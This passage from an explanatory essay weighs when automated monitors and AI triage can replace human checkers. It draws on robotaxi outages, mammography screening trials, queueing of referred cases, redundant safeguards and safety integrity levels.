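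A shared flaw also makes a good record much less informative. In 20 years without a disturbance, the monitors would catch about 10,000 faults in a row. By the rule of three, that would suggest a miss rate below 0.03%, when the long-run rate is 1%. The rule assumes independent trials, but none of those faults would have tested the shared flaw, which only a disturbance exposes.

### The San Francisco power cut

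On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses, and that many of Waymo's driverless taxis blocked streets, some by stopping in the middle of intersections.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car would ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. This precaution was sensible for one uncertain car but worked badly when hundreds of cars met dark signals on the same evening.

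Waymo (2026) described the sequence in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Signals began to fail at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops there of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautioned that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so it doesn't show how many cars were stuck at dark signals.

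CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a smaller figure from a city hearing, 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Waymo told the hearing that about 70 people are available at any time to help its fleet worldwide. If 400 cars asked for help at once and each request took a minute, the last car would wait nearly six minutes, even with all 70 people helping cars in San Francisco. A company with plenty of staff for an average day could still have far too few for that evening.

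The power cut also interfered with the response. It knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, so it isn't clear how much the network failure contributed. The company had already begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because some of its facilities had lost power.

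Stalled cars do more harm when other people urgently need the road. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (Mass Transit, 2026) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo said it knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car themselves. The cars also got in one another's way. A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

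Experts drew different lessons from the outage. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, want companies to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a cellular connection, and that less human interference would make them safer. Both views could be right, because cars that need less help put less strain on the people who provide it, but some cars will still need help at once.

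Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and can mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. These changes should help in another power cut, but other events can also stop many cars. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

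The common cause can also lie inside the system. More than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The service partly resumed in August, but Baidu hadn't publicly explained the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

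Cars that share software can also repeat the same mistake in the same place. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into one construction zone on a California freeway. Bad signs or bad luck might explain the same mistake by three human drivers, but a shared flaw is a likelier explanation when the cars run the same software. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that this happened despite corrective action after similar incidents in May. Six days later, the state banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market that had them. A shared flaw can therefore take a whole fleet off the road, though one successful repair can also fix every car.

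### When the estimate itself is wrong

The calculations so far take the monitor's 1% miss rate as given. Ord and colleagues argue that a risk estimate really gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 when the report is flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe. This makes the overall probability about 1,000 times higher than the report's figure.

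Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody at the factory made a serious error and the true miss rate is 50% rather than 1%. The average miss rate is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50%, or 3.45%, and more than two-thirds of that comes from the possible error. If a fire would cost $200 million and the watcher catches only 5% of the misses, the break-even miss rate is 3%, so the possible error is enough to justify her wage. If a fire would cost $2 million, it does not change the decision.

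The 3.45% miss rate is an average across two possibilities, a good monitor and a bad one. A factory with a 3.45% miss rate would have a 29% chance of at least one fire in 20 years. The actual chance is 14%, because the factory probably has a good monitor, but with a bad one it should expect about five fires. If 1,000 factories bought the same model, they would have about 100 fires in 20 years if the model was good, or about 5,000 if it was bad and nobody intervened.

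The owner should therefore change their mind quickly after a first missed fault. A bad monitor is 50 times as likely as a good one to miss a given fault, so one miss raises the chance that the monitor is bad from 5% to about 72%. The average miss rate rises to 36%, and the owner should bring back the watcher even if a fire costs only $2 million.

Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think that serious errors are common enough to matter. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, where a slip can kill, studies suggest that about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. They divide possible mistakes into three kinds:

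- **Theory.** The background understanding is wrong. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.
- **Model.** The theory is adequate, but somebody applies it too narrowly. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8.
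- **Calculation.** Somebody makes a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

The factory could make all three kinds of mistake. Its engineers might misunderstand how the heater fails, insert test faults that don't resemble real ones, or confuse an error rate per reading with one per run.

Their main case is the safety of particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. An influential analysis for one American collider put the risk of a particular disaster below 2 in a billion a year. The argument needed about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers found a gap. The analysis had relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would have been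 alive to observe the alternative. Correcting the gap still gave a risk below one in a trillion a year, so a flawed argument doesn't mean that the danger is real.

Ord and colleagues argue that if an extremely low risk estimate is wrong, the true risk is more likely to be higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. The same is largely true of a 1% miss rate. A 5% chance that the monitor misses nothing lowers the average only to 0.95%, while a 5% chance that it misses half raises it to 3.45%.

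Others worry that the argument would prohibit everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't cause a disaster. The reply is that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. A monitor with a broken sensor, by contrast, is a plausible cause of a fire. Ord and colleagues also limit the argument to very high stakes, saying that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire doesn't warrant this analysis.

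The weakest part of the calculation is the choice of numbers for the error. Ord and colleagues concede that the probability of disaster if the argument fails is the hardest to estimate. For a monitor with a claimed miss rate of 1%, plausible guesses give very different averages:

| Chance that the claim is wrong | True miss rate 10% | True miss rate 50% | True miss rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09% | 1.49% | 1.99% |
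| 5% | 1.45% | 3.45% | 5.95% |
| 10% | 1.90% | 5.90% | 10.90% |

People can justify the decision they already want by choosing a number near the bottom right to keep the watcher or near the top left to dismiss her. The factory can narrow the range by having different people repeat the tests, or by finding separate evidence that doesn't share the original assumptions. Ord and colleagues recommend both, along with a team assigned to argue that the risk is real.

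Checking the supplier's claimed miss rate may reduce the average miss rate more than buying a better monitor. A monitor with a claimed miss rate of 0.1%, but the same 5% chance of a 50% miss rate, would lower the average only from 3.45% to 2.6%. Keeping the original monitor and halving the chance that its claimed rate is wrong would lower the average to 2.2%. In the factory where a fire could kill ten people, the limit allowed only 0.04% of faults to become fires. Even a monitor with a claimed miss rate of zero would exceed that limit if there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that it missed half of all faults.

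## Leaving only the clear cases to the machine

So far the factory has chosen to watch every run, none, or only those in the riskiest hours. It could also choose run by run. In *selective automation*, a system decides the cases where it is confident and passes the rest to a person.

Suppose software rates each run beforehand from the condition of the heater and the contents of the batch, and the 900 safest-looking runs a year contain only 10% of the faults. About one in 18,000 of those runs has a fault, while the rate for the other 100 is about one in 220. If a fire costs $200 million and a watcher catches 80% of the monitor's misses, she prevents an expected loss of $89 on each safer run and $7,200 on each riskier one. She costs $150 a run, so the factory should pay her to watch only the 100 riskier runs each year instead of all 1,000.

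### How one cut-off sets both the workload and the errors

Researchers call the share of cases that a system handles alone its *coverage*. The error rate within that share also matters. At the factory, coverage is 90%, and one in 18,000 of the cleared runs has a fault.

A single cut-off on the software's score determines both coverage and the error rate. If the factory moves the cut-off to clear more runs, coverage rises. The error rate also rises if the scores put the runs in roughly the right order, because the extra runs look riskier than those already being cleared.

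*Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* (2019) measured this trade-off with software that scores breast X-rays from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of cancer. If the software had cleared every scan that scored 5 or less, radiologists would have had 47% fewer scans to read but would have missed 7% of the cancers they could have found. With a cut-off of 2, they would have had 17% fewer scans to read and missed 1% of those cancers. A quarter of these scans showed cancer, which is much rarer in real screening, so the reduction in reading could be different there.

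When events are rare, a decision to clear a scan is nearly always correct, as is a monitor's decision not to raise an alarm. If 6 women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening can find, software that cleared half of all scans at random would be correct for about 99.4% of them but would miss about half the cancers. A screening programme therefore also needs to know the miss rate, which is the share of all cancers that are in cleared scans.

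The scores also need to be *calibrated*, meaning that the stated probabilities match the actual rates. Among scans that the software rates as having a 1 in 5,000 chance of cancer, about 1 in 5,000 should turn out to have it. If the true figure is 1 in 500, a programme that clears 100,000 such scans will leave 200 cancers unread instead of the expected 20. The software might still rank the scans perfectly, so a test of ranking wouldn't reveal the problem. A programme doesn't need stated probabilities if it directly measures the error rate at its chosen cut-off, but then a given score has to keep the same meaning after the test.

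A threshold set on past cases often doesn't suit new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography software on past scans from Britain's National Health Service and then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold. A software update can have a similar effect. In Norway, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) found that an older version of one product gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version to 93.5%. Anyone who kept the old threshold after the update would have changed their screening policy without meaning to.

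The rarer the errors should be, the more closely the scores must match reality. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) built a simulated agent from a company's purchasing records and compared its confidence in each step with how often the step matched what the company had done. The two differed by 3.4 percentage points on average. That may be good enough for routing invoices, but in screening, a typical scan and a clearly normal one differ by only about 0.6 of a percentage point.

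Selective automation can still work with software that is worse than the people it relieves. An earlier German comparison, described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, tested software alone, the average radiologist alone, and a combination in which the software settled clearly normal scans and assisted with the others:

| | Cancers caught | Healthy scans correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
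| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Combination | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The software's overall accuracy includes many scans that it would have referred to a radiologist, so that figure is a poor measure of how the software performs on the scans it would handle alone.

### A certificate for unread mammograms

Breast screening is an obvious candidate for selective automation. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97% are normal, according to Vara, a Berlin company that makes screening software. On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining mammograms.

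The certificate allows Vara to offer this mode, but no screening programme has to use it. National guidelines govern how programmes read their scans, and Vara wrote that programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow". Vara expects the certificate to give guideline writers something to assess and to make larger trials possible.

Eight years earlier, in April 2018, the American regulator took a similar step by authorising IDx-DR, which examines images of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. IDx-DR is used in primary care, and no clinician interprets the images.

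### What the screening studies measured

Vara's main published evidence is PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Stefan Bunk is one of Vara's founders. The software helped radiologists by tagging 56.7% of scans as normal. It also had a "safety net" that prompted a radiologist to look again if she had passed a scan that the software classified as highly suspicious.

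Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two readers used the software, compared with 5.7 when neither did. With the software, they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, and some of these might never have caused harm.

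Scans weren't assigned to the groups at random, because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software. Some used it for scans tagged normal and then switched to their usual viewer for the harder ones, which left more cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this, giving most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be in either group. The result held up in several checks.

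A more basic limitation for Vara's new certificate is that two radiologists read every scan in PRAIM. As The Next Web points out, the study tested assistance to radiologists and not the mode that Vara can now sell. But the study does record what radiologists found in the scans that the software had tagged normal:

| Scans tagged normal | Software used | Software not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
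| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 | 262,055 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 1,162 | 3,067 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Scans per cancer | 7,700 | 4,300 | 5,800 |

The 45 cancers are 1.6% of the 2,881 that the study detected. Radiologists who used the software spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan tagged normal. If both readers took that long, they spent about 3,400 hours on the 154,891 scans in the first column, or 168 hours for each of the 20 cancers. For each of those cancers, they also recalled about 94 women who did not have cancer. On the other scans in that group, at 67 seconds each, readers found a cancer about every two and a half hours. If radiologists are scarce, this is a strong reason to move them to the scans where they find more cancers.

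Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Most of that advantage doesn't come from leaving scans unread, though. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and a programme could keep it while still reading every scan. Leaving the normal scans unread would mean missing the 20 cancers, however well the rest of the system performs.

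The software could miss more than 20 cancers, because the radiologists who found those 20 could see the "normal" tag and may have looked less carefully. Radiologists using the software found one cancer per 7,700 tagged scans, while those not using it found one per 4,300. At the second rate, the first group would have found 36 cancers. With so few cancers and groups that weren't randomly assigned, the gap could be partly due to chance or differences between the scans. But radiologists using the software also spent less time on scans tagged normal, a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for scans with no tag.

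The table also can't include cancers that everybody missed. Doctors diagnose these *interval cancers* later, between screenings, often after a woman notices a symptom. Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two or three years of follow-up to count them. In the Norwegian comparison, the software had given its top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, compared with roughly 90% of cancers found at screening. A miss rate based only on the cancers that radiologists found is therefore probably too low.

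The Swedish MASAI trial did count interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading, in which software scored each scan and marked suspicious areas. In the AI-supported group, two radiologists read scans with the top score of 10, and one read the rest.

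| | With software | Two readers, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. They observed 12% fewer, and the data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the system passed. The trial gives good evidence that one radiologist with software can replace two without it on most scans, though it doesn't establish that the software reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports a 44% reduction in reading work.

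In MASAI, one radiologist read each low-scoring scan instead of two, and Vara's new mode would remove that radiologist as well. The remaining radiologist in MASAI may have caught some cancers that the software scored low, which would have reduced the trial's interval-cancer rate. Neither MASAI nor PRAIM tested clearing women whose scans no radiologist had read.

A Spanish trial applied two strategies in parallel to the same 31,301 women, according to the French Institut national du cancer. In one, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software reported low-risk scans as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the software cleared 19,917 scans and left 11,384 for radiologists, which reduced the number of readings by 63.6%. The software strategy found about 15%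 more cancers but recalled nearly 15% more women, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

This design still gives every woman a human reading, so it shows which cancers people can find in scans that the software would leave unread. Unlike in PRAIM, the comparison doesn't depend on which scans a radiologist chose to read with the software. However, the overall gain of 15% doesn't mean that the cleared scans were free of cancer, because the software can help radiologists find more extra cancers in the remaining scans than are missed in the cleared ones. A cancer that both strategies missed would still appear only later, as an interval cancer.

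### Returning a site to full human reading

Vara uses a second system, called ATMON, to address the risk that its software will do worse outside a study. ATMON sets the cut-off at each screening site and tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, the health of the software and daily performance figures, including rates of cancer detection and recall. If these signals move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists, which Vara compares to an autopilot handing control back to the pilots.

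The protection this gives depends on how quickly each signal responds. A typical site in PRAIM screened about 2,000 women a month. If a new X-ray machine pushed the share of scans tagged normal from 57% to 70%, the change would stand out within a week. But the same site found only about 12 cancers a month. If the software began to miss a tenth of them, the monthly count would fall to about 11, which often happens by chance. The site would have to screen for more than two and a half years, long enough to expect around 400 cancers, before a drop of that size clearly stood out.

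Pooling data from all sites would help detect problems they share. Vara reports more than 250,000 screenings a month on its software, which should yield roughly 1,500 cancers, so a 10% fall in detections across all sites would be visible within about a month. A fault at a single site would not show up in the pooled total. ATMON can therefore be good at detecting changed conditions but poor at detecting missed cancers, particularly at one small site.

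The EU's AI Act will also require some human oversight of AI in medical devices like Vara's, which it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use and can intervene or stop them. The Next Web reports that this duty applies to these devices from 2 August 2028.

Vara presents ATMON as the continuous human oversight that the Act will require. This is plausible if oversight means being able to stop a system that has gone wrong, but less so if it means being able to correct an individual decision. ATMON acts on a whole site, so it would not correct a single scan wrongly labelled normal, and no radiologist would have seen that scan.

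### Similar accuracy, different workloads

Two systems with the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review, depending on whether their errors are among the cases they are unsure about. Suppose two agents are each right on 80 cases out of 100, the reviewers never make a mistake, and a buyer wants 95 correct answers. The reviewers then have to catch 15 of the 20 errors. If 15 of the first agent's errors are among its 20 least confident answers, the reviewers need to check only those 20. If the second agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, they have to check 75.

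Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, found a real difference of this kind. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and stated its confidence. The researchers chose a confidence cut-off using some of the cases, then tested it on others they had set aside, to check that it hadn't worked only by chance.

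| System | Accuracy alone | Cases for human review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

Each review share is the share of cases that the system had to send to people to meet a target of 76% correct answers. On 10,000 cases a month, the slightly more accurate system would send people 960 more cases than the other. At ten minutes each, those cases would take 160 hours a month, or about one full-time job.

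A 76% target leaves almost a quarter of the answers wrong, so the comparison is useful for choosing between systems but doesn't show that either is fit to work unattended. The basic method also counts every error equally. Chatrath and colleagues let users add a separate limit on severe failures, and a process like the factory's would need that limit.

When work has many steps, the share of cases that need a person is higher than the share of steps that do. The purchasing cases that Pal and Bhattacharya studied had about six recorded events each. If a system referred 10% of steps to a person, independently of one another, 47% of six-step cases would be referred at least once. In their formula, each referred step raises the total cost by the difference between the cost of a human decision and the cost of an automatic one.

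### When reviewers get a queue of hard cases

Estimates of how well a combined system works often assume that reviewers will be as accurate on the referred cases as they are on ordinary ones. If the machine handles a share k of the cases alone and gets a share a of those right, and the reviewers get a share h of the referred cases right, the combined accuracy is

ka + (1 − k)h.

Suppose the machine handles 70% of cases alone and is right on 98% of them. If the reviewers who handle the rest are right 95% of the time, the combined accuracy is 97.1%, which meets a 95% target. But the reviewers get the harder cases, and if they are right on only 80% of those, the combined accuracy falls to 92.6% and the system misses the target.

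Chatrath and colleagues point out that referred cases may be harder, and suggest reporting the lowest reviewer accuracy at which a system would still meet its target. In this example, that minimum is 88%. The buyer can then test whether reviewers reach it on referred cases.

Seeing only the hard cases could also help reviewers. In PRAIM, removing the scans tagged normal would have raised the rate of detected cancers from 6.2 per 1,000 scans to 14.2 per 1,000 among those remaining, and people tend to miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. But radiologists would lose the quick, easy scans that break up the day and keep them familiar with normal breasts. Neither PRAIM nor MASAI tested which effect is larger.

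The share of reading time saved is also smaller than the share of scans left unread. In PRAIM, scans tagged normal made up 56.7% of the total but took less time to read than the others. At the study's average reading times, leaving them unread would save about 43% of the reading time, so cutting the number of radiologists by 57% would leave too few to read the remaining scans.

Shortages matter because queues grow sharply as reviewers approach their limit. In the simplest queueing model, with cases arriving at random and a reviewer who can handle 100 a day, the average time from referral to answer is 1 / (100 − referrals per day) working days. In an eight-hour day, that gives:

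| Referrals a day | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|
| 80 | 24 minutes |
| 95 | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 99 | 8 hours |
| 100 or more | Grows without limit |

In a system that handles 1,000 cases a day, raising the share of cases referred from 8% to 9.9% lengthens the wait from 24 minutes to eight hours. A small loss of confidence in the software could be enough to cause that increase in referrals.

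Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, used a mathematical model, without field data, to study when cases should go to software and when to experts. In the model, the software sometimes becomes less reliable for a while, and a controller decides whether to send each new case to the software or to a limited number of experts. Under the best policy, the controller refers fewer cases to the experts as their queue gets longer, because each referral delays the cases behind it, and more when the software becomes less reliable. These two rules conflict when the software deteriorates while the experts are already busy. Beyond a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no policy can keep errors within the safety limit without letting the queue grow forever.

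The model doesn't include mistakes by the experts or the option of turning work away, and both could change the best policy. If a missed event would be catastrophic, letting the software keep riskier cases because the experts are busy is a poor response. The factory could postpone the run instead. Scans in a screening programme could wait a few days with much less harm than a ten-minute delay would do at the factory, though a long backlog would delay cancer diagnoses.

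Vara's plan to return sites to full reading could run into the same limit. A site that had stopped reading 57% of its scans would suddenly have 2.3 times as many to read. If every programme that uses Vara's software had adopted the new mode, and a faulty update sent them all back to double reading at once, radiologists would have to work about 3,000 extra hours a month. A programme relying on this protection therefore has to keep some of the radiologists whose time it hoped to save, or arrange in advance to borrow others from somewhere the same fault wouldn't affect.

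## Backups, and checks on the monitor itself

If a factory can't keep enough watchers in reserve, adding a second safeguard is often cheaper than getting a more accurate monitor. Suppose the monitor misses 1 fault in 100, and the factory adds a thermal cut-off, a switch with its own sensor that breaks the heater's circuit above a set temperature. If the cut-off also fails in 1 fault out of 100, and the two fail independently, a fault gets past both only once in 10,000. With a fire that would cost $200 million, the expected loss from missed faults falls from $1,000 a run to $10. A watcher who caught 80% of the remaining faults would prevent $8 of that loss, at a cost of $150.

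The cut-off also lowers the accuracy that the factory needs from its monitor. With the cut-off, the factory could dismiss that watcher if the monitor missed fewer than 18.75% of faults, rather than fewer than 0.19%. A mediocre monitor could meet the 18.75% limit.

Testing becomes easier too. To show with 95% confidence that a single monitor misses fewer than 1 fault in 10,000, the factory would need about 30,000 faults without a miss. To show that two devices each miss fewer than 1 in 100, it would need 368 clean tests of each, or 736 in total. (Each device needs slightly more than the usual 299 because both claims have to be true at once.)

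A backup adds false stops. If the cut-off needlessly stopped 1% of runs at $300 each, it would cost $3 a run, or about a third of the $9.90 it saves when a fire costs $2 million. Using three monitors, and stopping the heater only when at least two agree, would reduce both kinds of error. If each monitor had the current error rates and they failed independently, they would miss 0.03% of faults and falsely stop 0.12% of harmless runs.

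The factory could also make a fire less harmful. If moving the chemical store away from the heater cut the cost of a fire from $200 million to $2 million, the expected loss would fall by a factor of 100, and the improvement wouldn't depend on detecting the fault. Besides alarms, IMO's 1971 recommendation on ships' engine rooms includes measures of this kind, such as screens that keep leaking fuel off hot surfaces and self-closing doors that confine a fire.

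### When both safeguards fail together

The hundredfold gain shrinks quickly if the safeguards share a weakness. If one cause, such as a power surge, made both fail in 1 out of every 1,000 faults, faults would get past them about 11 times as often as they would if the safeguards failed independently.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, give a formula for this. If two systems each miss a small share m of events, the share that both miss is approximately

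ρm + m²,

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For two devices at the factory that each miss 1%, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Faults both miss | Improvement over one device | Expected loss per run, $200 million fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 times | $10 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 50 times | $20 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 9 times | $110 |
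| 0.25 | 0.26% | 4 times | $260 |
| 0.6 | 0.61% | 1.6 times | $610 |

Above a correlation of about 0.18, the watcher who catches 80% of the remaining faults is worth her $150 again.

Gottschalk and colleagues studied whether redundancy could make driverless cars easier to test. They estimated that showing directly that a car's perception is safe enough would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Using two independent perception systems would reduce the requirement to about 52 million images, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

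They then measured the correlation between pairs of neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. With the same training data, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Giving the two networks different training data reduced it to 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Changing one network's structure or how its starting values were chosen made almost no difference. Penalising the networks for making the same mistakes on letters could bring the correlation below 0.3, but at the strongest setting their average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

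Different views of the same object helped more. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. Cameras, radar and laser sensors differ physically and might help even more, but the experiments didn't include them. In the tests of pairs, these networks were wrong on 9% to 34% of images, so the correlation could be different for systems that rarely fail. The results are a good reason not to assume independence, but they don't give a correlation for road vehicles or factory monitors.

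Gottschalk and colleagues also found that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. The factory's 736 tests would therefore support the figure of 1 in 10,000 only if the factory had other reasons to believe that the devices fail independently. A mechanical switch from another supplier, with its own sensor and the ability to break the circuit without external power, would provide better reasons than a second copy of the monitor. The factory should also use separate switches to disconnect the heater, since two good detectors can't turn it off if both rely on the same jammed switch.

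### What a safety integrity level means

IEC 61508 is an international standard for the *functional safety* of electronic safety equipment, including programmable devices. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, distinguishes requirements for what a protective system must do from requirements for how likely it must be to do it. For example, a heater's cut-off might have to disconnect the heater before the material ignites, and fail to do so in fewer than 1 in 100 faults.

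The standard has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, give these bands for random hardware failures:

| Level | Average probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
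| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column is for equipment that rarely has to act, like the cut-off, which is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The last column is for equipment that has to work frequently or continuously. Critical functions in railway signalling often need SIL 4.

According to Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, to earn a level a device needs both a good measured failure rate and a high enough *safe-failure fraction*, the share of its failures that either leave the process safe or trigger a diagnostic warning. For example, a cut-off has a higher fraction if a broken wire disconnects the heater than if it leaves the heater on. ABB, which sells safety equipment, describes verification as "far more than a quantitative exercise" because the design must also meet architectural constraints, such as those on redundancy,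 and demonstrate systematic capability.

Systematic capability is a graded measure of confidence that a device is free enough of built-in mistakes. PR electronics' *SIL Part 3* traces these mistakes mainly to human failures in design, engineering, operation or maintenance. Suppose a technician sets the cut-off above the temperature at which the material ignites. The switch may have an excellent measured failure rate, but it will be useless in every fire, and so will a backup with the same setting. The bands in the table don't include this kind of failure, so the standard also requires controls on how people specify, build, check and change the equipment.

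This approach only partly fits a learned monitor. Engineers can calculate failure rates for its power supply and computer, and design the monitor so that a crash stops the heater. Showing that its judgements are correct is harder, because nobody has written down the full rule by which a neural network separates dangerous temperature traces from harmless ones. The network can run exactly as built and still miss a fault. Its measured 1% miss rate depends on the mix of faults in the test and can change when the process changes, so engineers can't treat it as a 1% hardware failure rate or use it to place the monitor in SIL 1 or SIL 2.

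A practical answer is to base most of the safety case on the simple cut-off and rely little on the learned monitor. If an assessor assumes the monitor catches only 90% of the faults that defeat the cut-off, the two together miss 0.1% of all faults. If a fire costs $200 million, the expected loss is then $100 a run, so the watcher's wage would exceed the loss even if she could prevent all of it.

### A quiet monitor may be dead

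A monitor that has stopped working can look exactly like one that has nothing to report. The factory can find such failures by testing the monitor regularly, and the time between tests determines how long a failed monitor is likely to stay in service.

Let hidden failures happen at a constant rate λ, and let T be the time between tests. If every test finds and repairs any failure, the chance that the monitor is dead rises from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one. It rises in a nearly straight line, so its average is

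λT / 2.

A monitor with one hidden failure every ten years has a λ of 0.1 a year. With yearly tests, it is not working 5% of the time (0.1 × 1 / 2). The table combines this with the 1% of faults that the monitor misses when it is working.

| Time between tests | Share of time dead | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | 5.95% |
| One month | 0.42% | 1.41% |
| One week | 0.10% | 1.10% |
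| One day | 0.01% | 1.01% |

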